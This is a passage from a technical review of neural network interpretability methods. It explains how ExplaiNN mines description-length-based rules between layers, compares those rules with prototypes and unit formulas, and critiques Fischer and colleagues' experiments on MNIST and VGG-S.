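The search tests only where a concept appears, so a NOT in the formula does not show that the concept suppresses the unit. In the small example, NOT blue helps because the unit is inactive at the two blue water positions. It may be inactive there because it responds to foam and calm blue water has none. Hesse and colleagues tested for suppression with the pasted patches they used to study encoded absences. In the VGG19 channels whose formula contained a NOT, the average activation was 2.53 after adding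 a random patch and 2.51 after adding a patch of the concept under NOT. In ResNet-50 it was 0.15 in both cases. The concepts under NOT therefore had no suppressing effect beyond that of a random patch.

### Compared with a prototype

| | Prototype | Rules for a network | Formula for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The network's weights and a chosen unit | Example inputs and the network's answers, and for some methods its weights or activations | The unit's activations on images with labelled regions |
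| What it produces | A picture | Conditions that lead to a class | A combination of named concepts |
| How to test it | Ask people to predict activations, or compare its activations with those of real images | Measure fidelity on new inputs | Measure overlap on new images, or add a concept and measure the change |

A formula can only use concepts that have labels. Mu and Andreas found a unit that responds to vertical rails, but their labels didn't include that concept, so the best short formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". A prototype could show the rails directly, because the search that produces it doesn't use labels. But a formula can also describe things that aren't visible. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and found a unit that is active when the first sentence contains the word "man" and the second doesn't.

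Because Mu and Andreas's threshold counts only the top 0.5% of positions, their formulas, like prototypes, describe a unit's strongest responses and ignore the rest of its range. Fidelity counts every input in the test set, but it measures only whether the rules' answers match the network's. Like top-activating images, it can't separate a cause from something that always accompanies it, unless someone also tests changed inputs.

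## Finding rules between groups of units

ExplaiNN, the algorithm Fischer and colleagues use to find their rules, searches for groups of units that act together. Mu and Andreas's formulas don't show these groups because they describe one unit at a time, and neither do most rules for whole networks, which predict a class. In an ExplaiNN rule X → Y, the head X is a group of labels or units in one layer, and the tail Y is a group of units in another.

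### From activations to a table

The first steps only prepare the data:

1. Run a set of images through the trained network.
2. Record the activations in two layers, one of which may be the output layer.
3. Count a hidden unit as on if its activation is above 0 and off otherwise. In the output layer, only the image's label is on.
4. For each image, list everything that is on.

For three images of handwritten digits and a layer with three units, the result might look like this.

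| Label | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | What is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 4, unit 1, unit 3 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 9, unit 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 1, unit 2, unit 3 |

Here unit 1 is on whenever the label is 4 or 9, which gives the rule "4 or 9 → unit 1". ExplaiNN starts from the output layer, so its first rules have labels in the head. These rules go in the opposite direction to the network's computation, and their converses need not hold. For example, unit 1 might also be on for many 7s in a larger dataset.

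In a convolutional layer, every position in a filter's map gets its own column. A 3 × 3 filter fits at 26 × 26 positions in a 28 × 28 image, so one first-layer filter contributes 676 columns. A rule can therefore refer to a specific part of the image.

### Why ordinary mining returns millions of rules

Rule mining began with tables like this one, often lists of products that customers bought together. The classic approach sets a minimum for how often a rule's head and tail occur together and a minimum for its confidence, the share of rows containing the head that also contain the tail. It keeps every rule that meets both.

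One regularity produces a huge number of redundant rules. Suppose ten units in one layer and ten in another are always on for the same images. Any of the 1,023 non-empty groups from the first layer can be the head of a rule, and any of the 1,023 from the second can be the tail. That makes 1,046,529 rules, all with 100% confidence and all describing the same fact.

Fischer and Vreeken (2019), in *Sets of Robust Rules, and How to Find Them*, used a real dataset that described 8,124 mushrooms by about 120 yes-or-no attributes. Apriori, a standard mining algorithm, returned close to 10 million rules even when each had to cover at least 10% of the mushrooms with at least 90% confidence.

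Statistical tests don't solve the problem, because a rule can be significant and still repeat another one. With so many candidates, some rules also pass by chance. On tables of pure noise with 10,000 rows and 100 columns, one method based on a significance test and another based on frequency found up to millions of rules. Fischer and Vreeken's own algorithm, GRAB, which was the predecessor of ExplaiNN, found none. On the mushroom data, GRAB found 65 rules, while three competing methods found between 7,000 and 81,000.

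### Choosing rules by description length

GRAB and ExplaiNN judge a whole set of rules at once, using the minimum description length principle (MDL). Imagine sending the table to someone who must be able to rebuild it exactly. You can send some rules first and then use them to shorten the rest of the message. *Seqret* (2025), which uses the same principle to find rules about the order of events, writes the total length as

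L(M) + L(D | M).

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model M, which here is the set of rules. L(D | M) is the number of bits needed to describe the data D to a receiver who already has the rules. The best set of rules minimizes L(M) + L(D | M). No message is actually sent, since only its length matters.

A rule that repeats other rules increases L(M) without reducing L(D | M). A rule that fits a coincidence reduces L(D | M) by a few bits at most, usually fewer than are needed to describe the rule.

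### A worked example

*Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules* gives an example table with 100 rows and four items, A, B, C and D. Each item is a column, which can be a label or a unit. A is on in 40 rows, B in 35, C in 33 and D in 35. The candidate rule A → BC applies in the 40 rows where A is on, and holds in the 30 of those where B and C are both on too.

Most of the bits specify the rows in which an item is on. If the receiver knows that A is on in 40 of 100 rows, there are C(100, 40) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁸ ways to choose those 40 rows. The sender and receiver can agree on a numbering of these choices, and the sender then transmits one number, which takes log₂ C(100, 40) ≈ 93.47 bits.

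| What the message contains | Bits without the rule | Bits with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rows with A | 93.47 | 93.47 |
| Which 30 of A's 40 rows have both B and C | – | 29.66 |
| Rows with B (35, or the 5 that remain) | 89.82 | 26.17 |
| Rows with C (33, or the 3 that remain) | 87.93 | 17.30 |
| Rows with D | 89.82 | 89.82 |
| How often each item is on | 14.88 | 14.88 |
| The rule itself | – | 13.14 |
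| Total | 375.92 | 284.44 |

The saving comes entirely from B and C. Sending them separately takes 177.75 bits. The receiver already knows which 40 rows contain A, so the rule allows 30 rows to be chosen from those 40, which takes far fewer bits than choosing about 35 out of 100. That one choice fills in 30 of B's rows and 30 of C's. Including the few remaining rows, B and C now take 73.13 bits, which is 104.62 fewer.

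Describing the rule takes 13.14 of these bits: 4.04 for the sizes of the head and tail, 5.99 for naming A, B and C, and 3.11 for the number of rows in which the rule holds. The net saving is 91.48 bits.

The method allows 3.72 bits to state how often an item is on, but a real message would need 6.66 bits to distinguish the 101 possible counts from 0 to 100. Using realistic figures throughout would reduce the net saving by only about 2 bits, so it makes little difference here.

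By the same arithmetic, A → BC shortens the message only if it holds in at least 17 of A's 40 rows, with the totals unchanged. If A, B and C were independent, all three would be on together in only about five rows.

It also shows why one rule with two units in its tail can be better than two rules with one each. Suppose A's other ten rows contain neither B nor C. The rules A → B and A → C would then describe the data equally well, but the sender would have to describe two rules and specify the same 30 rows twice, which would take about 321 bits in total instead of 284. The longer tail records that B and C are on in the same images, which the two separate rules don't express.

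ExplaiNN does not select a rule for high confidence alone. Suppose a unit is on in 90 of 100 images, including all ten images of a 4. The rule "4 → unit" has a confidence of 100%, but we learn almost nothing about 4s from it. Specifying the unit's rows takes 44 bits without the rule. With the rule, 80 rows remain, and specifying them takes 69 bits because there are many more ways to choose 80 rows out of 100 than to choose 90. The rule makes the message longer, so ExplaiNN rejects it.

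### Tolerating missing units

Activations are noisy, and a strict rule fails in every row where any unit in its tail is off. ExplaiNN therefore lets a rule hold when at least k of the tail's units are on, and adds a list of corrections so the receiver can still rebuild the table exactly.

For example, suppose A is on in 40 of 100 rows, and a tail has four units that are on only in those rows. All four are on in 20 of the rows. In each of the other 20, one unit is off, and each unit is off in five of these rows. Sending the four units separately takes 359 bits. The strict scheme of the worked example requires all four units to be on, so the rule holds in only 20 rows and the data take 268 bits. If three units are enough, the rule holds in all 40 rows, and the sender only needs to correct 20 of the 160 entries, which takes 84 bits. These figures leave out the few bits that describe the rule.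 ExplaiNN tries every value of k and keeps the one that gives the shortest message.

A rule's head can also be tolerant, so that the rule applies when at least M of the head's N items are on, as in the M-of-N conditions that Towell and Shavlik extracted. Requiring all N items gives an AND, and requiring only one gives an "any of" head.

### Why labels need "any of" heads

An image has only one label, so a rule with the head "4 and 9" would never apply. GRAB allows only heads that join labels with "and", which is one reason Fischer and colleagues needed a new algorithm. A rule that describes what several classes share must apply when any of their labels is on.

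Allowing several labels in a rule's head can decide whether the method finds a pattern at all. For example, with 100 images, ten of each digit, a unit might be on for every image of six digits and off for the rest. Specifying the 60 rows where it is on takes 93.5 bits. A rule for just one of the six digits leaves 50 rows to specify, which takes 96.3 bits, so the message becomes longer. A single rule with all six labels in its head leaves no rows to specify. It takes about 38 bits to describe, which saves about 56 bits overall.

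However, the score can miss a real association if a unit is on in more than half of the images. Suppose the unit is on for every image of two digits and for half of the images of each other digit, which again makes 60 rows. A rule for the two digits covers 20 of these rows and leaves 40. There are as many ways to choose 40 rows out of 100 as there are to choose 60, so the rule saves nothing, even though the unit is on twice as often for those digits as for the rest. This could matter in early layers. Tursynbek and colleagues found that units in the first layer of VGG-19 were on more than half the time.

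### The search

The score can compare any two sets of rules, but there are too many sets to compare them all. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) points out that even a layer with 64 units has about 2⁶⁴ possible groups, or 18 billion billion. Each rule combines two groups, and a model can contain any selection of rules, so there are far more possible sets of rules than groups.

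Fischer and Vreeken also showed that the score lacks the mathematical properties that would allow a shortcut. In one example, B is on in 700 of a table's 1,000 rows. A₁ is on in 500 of those 700 rows, A₂ in another 100 and A₃ in the last 100. Not counting the bits needed to describe the rule, adding A₃ → B saves 252 bits if the model already contains A₁ → B, and 470 bits if it also contains A₂ → B. A rule can therefore save more bits when other rules are present, so a search that adds one rule at a time may reject a rule that would have been useful later.

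ExplaiNN nevertheless searches greedily, taking whichever step saves the most bits at the time. It starts with no rules between the layers and proceeds in two stages.

To add rules, ExplaiNN takes each unit in the tail layer and lists the head items for which it is usually on, meaning those whose confidence exceeds a threshold, θ. If θ is 0.6 and a unit is on for 90% of 4s, 80% of 9s, 70% of 7s and 20% of 1s, the list is 4, 9, 7. The algorithm then tries the heads {4}, {4, 9} and {4, 9, 7}, and adds the best one if it shortens the message. With ten labels, it tries at most ten heads per unit instead of 1,023. However, this stage never tries {4, 7}, because 9 comes between them in the list.

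The first stage produces rules with one unit in the tail. ExplaiNN then looks for pairs of rules with similar heads and joins their tails. The second threshold, μ, is the most items by which the two heads may differ. With μ = 1, ExplaiNN can merge a rule for {4, 9} with a rule for {4, 7, 9}, but not with a rule for {4, 7}, since those heads differ by two items. For the merged rule's head, it tries both the items that the two heads share and all the items in either head. It carries out the merges that shorten the message most and repeats this stage until no merge shortens it further.

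ExplaiNN can undo some poor early choices by merging rules with similar heads, whereas GRAB merges only rules with the same head. Lowering θ and raising μ widens the search but makes it slower. Fischer and colleagues say that the widest search always gives the best score, but even that search is greedy, so ExplaiNN may not find the best set of rules.

In the worst case, the time for merging grows with the fourth power of the number of units in the tail layer, so merging would take 16 times as long if that layer doubled in size. In practice the search is much faster because MDL keeps the number of rules small. Fischer and colleagues report that it handles several thousand units.

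### Chaining rules across layers

ExplaiNN compares two layers at a time. To follow a class further into a network, Fischer and colleagues first look for rules from the labels to the last hidden layer. They then use the tails of these rules as heads to search the layer below, and repeat this down to a convolutional layer. They call the resulting chain, X → Y → Z, a trace of the information flow.

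Chaining two strong rules can produce a weak one. Suppose 100 images show totem poles, and a group of units Y is on for 80 of them. Y is also on for 320 images without totem poles, so it is on for 400 in all. A group Z in the layer below is on for exactly those 320 images. The rules "totem pole → Y" and "Y → Z" both have a confidence of 80%, yet Z is never on for a totem pole, because the two rules hold for different images. Checking "totem pole → Z" directly would reveal this, using only activations the researchers have already recorded.

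### The test on planted rules

Nobody knows the correct set of rules for a real network, so Fischer and colleagues first tested ExplaiNN on artificial tables. Each had 10,000 rows and between 10 and 500 planted rules, with up to five items in each head and tail. The heads applied in 2% to 8% of the rows, and the rules held in 50% to 100% of those. The researchers flipped 0.1% of the entries at random and added five columns that belonged to no rule.

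In the first experiment, only one item of each head could be on in any row, as with labels. Most of the rules ExplaiNN returned were planted (high precision), and it found most of the planted rules (high recall). It returned no redundant rules.

The second experiment used 100 rules whose head items occurred together, and increased the noise in steps from 0.1% to 10% of all entries. At 10%, an item that should be on in 500 of the 10,000 rows is still on in about 450 of them and is wrongly on in about 950 others. Fischer and colleagues describe the algorithm as robust even when there was almost as much noise as signal.

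These tests show that the greedy search works when the data consist of rules, but not how well it works otherwise. The planted rules had exactly the form that ExplaiNN looks for, and the noise affected each entry independently. In a network, units respond to varying degrees and often share inputs, so one unusual image may switch off a whole group at once.

On real networks and ordinary hardware, ExplaiNN took minutes for MNIST and a set of flower photographs, and up to six hours for ImageNet. It returned between a few hundred and 3,000 rules, with more for larger networks and later layers. This is far fewer than ordinary mining returns, but still too many for one person to study closely, so someone has to choose which to examine.

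### Activation strength and inactive units

ExplaiNN treats activations of 0.01 and 12 the same. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that this may lose information that later layers use. In exchange, they get simple statements about which units are on. But if a unit responds weakly to almost everything and strongly to one class, its column hardly distinguishes that class from the others.

A later method keeps the strength of each activation. Pellegrina and Vandin (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling*, trained an MNIST network modelled on the one in the ExplaiNN paper and looked for conditions such as "this activation is at least t", with a separate threshold t for each unit. They tested which conditions in one first-layer filter were associated with the digits 1 and 7, which consist of straight lines. Units along a central vertical stroke were more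 active for these digits, and units on either side were less active.

To guard against coincidences, they kept the activations and gave the images random labels, repeating this ten times. They used the strongest associations in the relabelled data to help set a limit that patterns found with the original labels had to exceed. This keeps the chance of reporting even one false pattern to at most 5%, a guarantee that ExplaiNN doesn't offer.

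Pellegrina and Vandin suggest that on/off activations might have hidden the vertical stroke, though they don't report the results of an on/off version. Their experiment examined one unit at a time and required a chosen target, so it could not discover groups. Their test also doesn't remove redundant patterns. On six of the 12 other datasets they studied, all 5,000 of the highest-scoring patterns passed.

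Other methods also moved from on/off conditions to thresholds. *Prophecy* (2025) looks for conditions on one layer that imply a property of the network's output, such as a particular label. Its original version used on/off conditions, and the newer one allows any threshold. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) produces rules that link the inputs to the first hidden layer, each hidden layer to the next, and the last hidden layer to the class. One condition, for example, is that a certain unit's value is at most −0.37. A precise threshold keeps more information than an on/off condition, but a reader has to work out what the number means.

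ExplaiNN's rules also list only units that are on, so they can't express that a group of units is off for a certain class. Hesse and colleagues' work on encoded absences suggests that such information is common. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) describes each class by one set of units that should be on and another that should be off. Usually no single pattern fits every image of a class perfectly, so the paper relaxes this requirement. Verification software can then check properties of the patterns.

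### Other ways to find groups

Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024), in *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, have an aim close to ExplaiNN's, which is to find a small set of rules without repetition. They study graph networks, which classify structures made of linked nodes. Like ExplaiNN, their method, INSIDE-GNN, counts a unit as on when its activation is above 0, but its rules go from a group of hidden units to the class.

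INSIDE-GNN chooses its rules one by one, according to how surprising they are. It keeps a current estimate of how likely each unit is to be on at each node. In a small example, a rule describes two units that are on together in two graphs. The estimates for these four activations are 0.72, 0.34, 0.99 and 0.47, so the rule's information content is

−log₂ 0.72 − log₂ 0.34 − log₂ 0.99 − log₂ 0.47 = 3.13 bits.

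The method weighs this against the rule's length. After accepting a rule, it updates the estimates, so a near copy of it is no longer surprising. Unlike ExplaiNN, the method requires every unit in a group to be on.

Groups can also be found without rules. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) does this for features that sparse autoencoders learned from networks trained on data about gene activity in single cells. For each pair of features, it calculates

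PMI = log₂ [P(both on) / (P(first on) × P(second on))].

If two features are each on 1% of the time, both should be on 0.01% of the time by chance. If the real figure is 0.08%, the PMI is 3. An algorithm then divides the features into modules that tend to be on together. In one of the networks, it found 141 modules across 18 layers. Each layer could have up to 4,608 features but had only 6 to 12 modules, so a module may contain hundreds of features. The modules give a useful overview, but the tails of ExplaiNN's rules are usually much smaller, and the rules also connect them to a label or another layer.

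*Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) describes a way to find the few units that preserve most of the information in a layer. The method reduces each activation to one of two values, based on its sign, and then searches for the subset of a given size that loses the least information. This helps researchers choose which units to study, but it doesn't connect those units to classes.

### Activity, computation and cause

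A short description of a network's activity is not necessarily a good description of its computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three things that an interpretability method could describe in as few bits as possible: the activations, the parameters that matter for a given input, and the computation itself. It argues that researchers ultimately want to understand the computation. It classes sparse autoencoders and similar methods as describing activations, and its own method as describing parameters. By this classification, ExplaiNN describes activations, and only whether each unit is on or off. It does not use the weights between the two layers.

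ExplaiNN's rules therefore can't establish causes. Suppose one hidden unit detects pointed ears and another detects snow, and both are on in most photographs of huskies. ExplaiNN might find the rule "husky → ears, snow". As long as the activations stayed the same, the rule would be the same whether the weight from the snow unit to the husky output was large, zero or negative. Fischer and Vreeken similarly note that GRAB rewards correlation whether or not X causes Y in a rule X → Y. To find out whether a group of units affects the classification, someone has to change the units or their weights and measure the result, as Fischer and colleagues did for one ImageNet network.

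## Prototypes and rules on the same networks

Fischer and colleagues applied rules and prototypes to two networks. On a small classifier of MNIST digits, they made a prototype and a set of rules for the same filter and judged which was more informative. On VGG-S, a larger network trained on ImageNet, they mostly combined the two methods, using rules to choose groups of units and then making one prototype for each group.

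### Three filters in a digit classifier

The MNIST network had 20 filters in its first convolutional layer and 40 in its second, then a layer of 64 units and the ten outputs. It classified 99% of the test images correctly. Fischer and colleagues ran ExplaiNN, their rule-finding algorithm, between the labels and each convolutional layer. Each rule therefore links one or more digits, in its head, to a group of positions in the filters' maps, in its tail.

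They also tried a third method, the average activation map. For each digit, it shows the filter's average activation at every position over all images of that digit.

The prototype for filter 2 in the first layer was the maze, and the average maps looked like the digits. The rules marked smaller areas that several digits share. One group of positions at the top left was on for 2s and 3s, and another followed the top-left stroke of 4s and 9s.

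An average map can't show such groups because it averages each position separately. Suppose two positions are each on (1) in 50 of 100 images of a 4 and off (0) in the rest. The average is 0.5 at both positions, whether they are on in the same 50 images or in different ones. A rule that requires both positions to be on holds for 50 images in the first case and none in the second.

Filter 36 is in the second layer, where each position covers 8 × 8 pixels. Its rules followed horizontal strokes, and the same part of the map was on for the top strokes of 0, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. Fischer and colleagues concluded that the filter detects horizontal edges. They could not tell this from the prototype or the average maps.

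The digit 7 also has a horizontal top stroke but is not on their list. This may be because MNIST places each digit's centre of mass in the middle of the image. A 7 is top-heavy, so its top stroke is lower in the image than the top of a 0. If so, the rule reflects the height of the stroke as well as its direction.

The pictures for filter 36 have inconsistent labels. In the supplement, *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, the captions for the prototype and the average maps refer to filter 32, but the caption for the whole figure refers to filter 36. If the pictures came from different filters, comparing them would be meaningless. Fischer's doctoral thesis, *more than the sum of its parts* (2022), presents a later version of the study and labels both the prototype and the average maps as filter 36, so "32" is probably a misprint.

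Filter 12, in the first layer, is active around a digit instead of on it. Fischer and colleagues call this a negative of the digit, but they don't explain how a filter can respond to empty background. A positive bias would be enough to cause this. In a black area all the pixels are 0, so the filter's total equals its bias. If the bias is 0.05 and the weights are negative, the filter outputs 0.05 on empty background and usually 0 on ink, and ExplaiNN counts 0.05 as on.

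This would also explain why the rules outline the digits. A position in the corner would be on in every image, so a rule about it would be useless to ExplaiNN. Only positions that ink sometimes covers would appear in rules. The paper doesn't show a prototype of filter 12. If the explanation is right, the prototype would be a plain black image, which would be more informative than the maze because it would show that the filter responds to the absence of ink.

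Fischer and colleagues don't discuss how much these rules reflect the digits rather than the filter. A convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere, so filter 2 can't treat the top left of an image differently from the bottom right. The rule for 4s and 9s exists because both digits usually have ink in the same place, and a filter that responded to any ink might produce a similar rule. The rules do differ between filters, however, as filter 12 shows. To separate the two influences, the researchers could have run ExplaiNN on the pixels and looked for groups that appear only in the filter's activations.

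### Groups of units in VGG-S

VGG-S has five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected hidden layers, FC6 and FC7. Fischer and colleagues concentrated on this network because there was already a method for making clear prototypes of several of its units at once. They took the method from Øygard's blog post *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016). The search starts from a random image and blurs it between steps, gradually reducing the blur.

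Øygard also replaced each ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative totals. An ordinary ReLU passes back no gradient when its total is negative, so the search may never start. For convolutional units, the method maximises the activation at one position instead of over the whole map, which avoids filling the image with copies of a pattern.

The method produced less recognisable pictures for GoogLeNet and VGG-16. Øygard suggested that each layer discards details such as pose, and that the search has to fill them in again for every layer it works back through. The details filled in at different layers may be inconsistent, and the errors would build up in deeper networks. Fischer and colleagues also ran ExplaiNN on GoogLeNet and found sensible rules, including one that links four curly-haired dog breeds, but the prototypes were harder to interpret. VGG-S is therefore a favourable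 case for combining rules with prototypes.

One VGG-S rule links seven dog breeds, including the pug, the Pekinese and the Shih-Tzu, to five units in FC7. The prototype of all five units together shows the kind of face these breeds have. Fischer and colleagues found it hard to see anything meaningful in the five separate prototypes and concluded that the set of units encodes the information.

A second example concerns Siberian huskies and malamutes, which look very similar. ExplaiNN found FC7 units associated with both breeds, with huskies only, and with malamutes only. The prototype for both breeds shows shared features such as black and white fur. The one for huskies has more pointed ears and a more sharply defined head, and the one for malamutes has fluffier fur.

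The paper labels the husky group "Siberian husky AND NOT Malamute". This label could mislead readers, because ExplaiNN's rules can't express that a unit is off. The "NOT" means only that malamutes are missing from the head of the rule. For example, a unit might be on for 90% of huskies and 55% of malamutes. If ExplaiNN is limited to labels for which a unit is on more than 60% of the time, it can put huskies in the head but not malamutes, even though the unit is on for most malamutes. Fischer suggests adding negation to the rules in future, since networks also use the absence of features.

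The third example is the Great Dane, a breed with several coat colours and patterns. Its class prototype is a blend, and Fischer and colleagues could recognise little in it. ExplaiNN found three rules for the class, each with its own group of units, and the prototypes of the three groups show distinct coats.

The search can produce a blend for the same reason it did for the unit that responded to both snow and dogs. If the limit is on an image's overall size, a mixture of coats can score higher than any single coat, even though no real dog looks like the mixture.

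A set of varied prototypes can also separate such a blend. *Feature Visualization* describes a search that computes several images at once and penalises similarity between them. For one GoogLeNet filter, an ordinary prototype resembled the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the more varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the filter responds mainly to fur texture. The images that activated the filter most supported this, and included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. However, the penalty can introduce unrelated details.

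Fischer and colleagues compared the three Great Dane rules with a single class prototype, so their results don't show whether rules separate the coats better than a set of varied prototypes would. One advantage of rules is that anyone can list the photographs in which each one holds. If a group stands for one type of coat, its rule should hold mostly for dogs with that coat. The paper shows example photographs but doesn't report how many of the dogs that satisfy each rule have the expected coat.

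### Following a class through the layers

Fischer and colleagues also chained rules to make prototypes for successive layers. For totem poles, the groups in FC7 and FC6 gave pictures of carved animal ornaments, while groups in the last convolutional layer gave parts of the object, such as a vertical pole or a roof-like structure with eyes. The rules also showed where in the image the filters in that layer were active, for example at the top centre, which the prototypes alone would not show.

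A chain for nine other dog breeds led to pictures of animals seen from the side. In the convolutional layer, shapes like paws and legs appeared at the bottom of the image, and shapes like dog faces and clouds appeared at the top. Fischer and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting, because many training photographs show dogs from the side. They didn't test whether the network does worse on photographs taken from the front. If it does equally well on front and side views, the pictures may reflect only what is common in the data.

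In another experiment, Fischer and colleagues compared the original VGG-S with a version that had received further training on photographs of 102 kinds of flower. They found rules for the flower network and made prototypes of the same groups of units in both versions. The prototypes were almost identical, although the colours were less intense in those from the original network. The researchers concluded that the further training had mostly changed how the network combined existing features instead of creating new ones.

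The supplement calls this a "strong indication" that information about the flowers was already present in the original network, while the thesis says only that it might be an indication. The weaker wording seems more appropriate because further training often changes the earlier layers very little, and units whose incoming weights have hardly changed will have similar prototypes whatever information they carry.

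### Why a group prototype can be clearer

A group prototype can show what its members have in common, even when each member responds more strongly to something else. Suppose each unit in a group has the activation

f + 2u,

where f is the amount of a dog's face in the image and u is the amount of some other pattern, which is different for each unit. For a single unit, the search favours the other pattern because it counts twice as much. If the search maximises the sum for five units, the face counts five times and each of the other patterns still counts only twice. The table shows the best image when the squares of all the amounts can add up to at most 1.

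| Units in the group | Amount of face | Amount of each other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

The single-unit picture consists mostly of the other pattern, while in the five-unit picture the face is two and a half times as strong as anything else. Fischer and colleagues did not make this calculation, but it fits their observation that larger groups gave sharper and more interesting prototypes. It also suggests that pairs of units may not be enough. Of the 20 VGG-S groups whose sizes the supplement gives, 11 have only two units, and the largest has eight.

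If the units in a group have nothing in common, the group's prototype combines different things. Olah and colleagues added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron and got a black and white mosaic. They also found that many random directions, which combine a layer's units in arbitrary proportions, gave interpretable pictures, though less often than single units did. A clear picture is therefore weak evidence that a group is meaningful.

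Fischer and colleagues did not make prototypes of randomly chosen groups of the same size, so it is uncertain how much of the clarity comes from the rules and how much from maximising several units at once. They also don't report how active each of the five dog-face units was on the joint prototype. One or two units could account for most of the total activity.

The single units may also be less obscure than their prototypes. *Peeking inside Convnets* shows prototypes of single units in the last convolutional layer of the same network, and some clearly contain a spaniel's head, a bird's head or a coastline. For other units, the prototype is unclear but the top-activating images share a theme, such as a grid or a blurred background. Fischer and colleagues didn't show top-activating images for the five dog-face units, so they established only that the separate prototypes were unhelpful.

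Even so, the rules help with choosing units. In 2017, Olah and colleagues wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", and ExplaiNN can at least suggest groups of units worth examining. But a rule's tail is a list of unit numbers, so readers still need a prototype or a set of photographs to see what those units respond to.

Görgün, Fischer and colleagues make a similar distinction. Methods that find groups or paths in a network show where information is, while prototypes show what that information is. In VITAL, they chose the three channels that contributed most to a class and made a separate picture of each. For the pineapple class, some of these pictures showed collections of fruit, which the researchers considered a sign of overfitting. They leave choosing sets of neurons automatically to future work.

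### Cutting the weights to a class

Fischer and colleagues also tested whether VGG-S uses the units that the rules select when it recognises a class. For each class, they zeroed the weights to the class output from all the FC7 units that ExplaiNN had linked to that class, then measured how often the network still recognised it. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen weights to the same output.

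For every class, cutting the weights from the rule-selected units lowered accuracy much more than the random cuts did, usually to 0. The network often predicted a closely related class instead, such as "spotted salamander" for a fire salamander, "dumbbell" for a barbell or "monastery" for a palace.

This is the study's best evidence that the rules find units that matter. Cutting the weights lowered accuracy, which would not have happened if most of them had been zero or negative. Together, the selected units must therefore provide evidence for their classes.

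However, random weights are easy to outperform. Suppose the "pug" output has 4,000 incoming weights. For a typical photograph of a pug, it scores 20, and the next highest class scores 15. Ten units contribute 1 each to the pug score, and the other 3,990 contribute 10 in total.

| Weights cut | Average pug score afterwards | Pug still scores highest? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Yes |
| Ten at random | 19.95 | Yes |
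| Ten with the largest contributions | 10 | No |

Any method that finds the ten strong units will produce the large drop, and sorting the units by their average contribution finds them. No other ten weights could lower the average score more. Fischer and colleagues did not compare the rules with such a ranking, or with the simpler choice of the largest weights. Their experiment shows that ExplaiNN finds important units, but not that finding them requires rules. Geng and colleagues' later work on other ImageNet networks makes the missing comparison more important, since they found that a handful of units is often enough to decide a prediction.

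The way the paper reports the random cuts also makes the difference look larger. For each class, it plots the 90% quantile of the accuracies after random cuts, so about nine out of ten random cuts gave this accuracy or a lower one. A value near the bottom of the random results would be a stricter comparison, although it would probably change little where the rule-based cut reduced accuracy to 0 and random cuts left it high.

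Accuracy can also fall without any loss of information about the class. If some units added 10 to the pug score for every photograph, they would not help distinguish pugs from anything else. Cutting their weights could still reduce accuracy to 0, and adding 10 to the output's bias would restore it. This extreme case is unlikely because ExplaiNN would probably not select units that are on for every image. But a drop in the class score across all images may explain part of the result, and the researchers could have measured that part by readjusting the bias after each cut.

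Finally, the experiment tests the units rather than their prototype images. It cuts all the rule-selected units for a class at once, so it doesn't show how much the five-unit group contributes to recognising pugs, or whether it contributes by detecting the face shown in its prototype. If it does, cutting only those five weights should affect recognition more in photographs of a pug's face than in photographs taken from behind. Fischer and colleagues raise none of these objections.

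### How fair the comparison is

On MNIST, the prototype depends on the filter's weights and the search, and uses no digits. ExplaiNN uses the filter's activations at every position for thousands of real digits, along with their labels. This is why only the rules show which digits share a stroke.

Fischer and colleagues partly acknowledge this difference, but they still describe the prototype as failing to reveal what the rules reveal. It would be more accurate to say that the maze shows roughly which spacing of light and dark the filter responds to most strongly, while the rules show where the filter is active for particular digits.

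The average activation map is a fairer comparison, since it uses the same images, positions and labels. A slightly better version might find many of the same groups as ExplaiNN. It would list, for each position, the digits for which the filter is usually on, and give positions with the same list the same colour. Positions along the top-left stroke of 4s and 9s would share a colour. ExplaiNN begins with similar lists, then uses description length to choose and merge rules. Fischer and colleagues did not try the simpler version, so their MNIST results don't show how much choosing and merging rules this way adds.

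Maximising filter 36 at one position would give a fairer prototype, an 8 × 8 pixel picture that could show directly whether the filter prefers a horizontal edge. Showing the filter a horizontal line and then a vertical one would be an even simpler test. The paper reports neither, so the description of filter 36 as an edge detector depends on how the researchers interpreted the pattern of its rules.

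The same is true of every prototype description in the study. No one outside the team judged the pictures, and the team chose which ones to show. ExplaiNN returned up to 3,000 rules for a pair of layers, but the paper and its supplement illustrate only a few dozen. The examples show that clear groups exist, but not how common they are.

The class names above the pictures may also influence what people see. One group of two units is linked to jackfruits and squirrel monkeys. Fischer and colleagues see a round shape and a distinctive texture in the group's prototype, and invite readers to look up the top of the monkey's head, which they say looks surprisingly like a jackfruit. Another group is linked to two butterflies and a mushroom, the agaric. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the spotted wings resemble the mushroom's cap. Both suggestions may be right, but someone who already knows the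 names will look for a resemblance.

One of the VITAL tests avoided this problem by hiding the class names, and researchers could do the same for group prototypes. If people who didn't know the classes described the five-unit picture as a flat-faced dog, that would support the original interpretation.

The MNIST rules would be just as simple to test. One group of people could see a filter's rules, another its prototype and a third its average maps. Everyone would then mark where they expect the filter to be active on a new digit. Researchers could also test the rules without participants, by counting how often each rule holds on the 10,000 test images. Fischer and colleagues report the network's accuracy on these images but not how well the individual rules predict its activations.

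### Choosing a method

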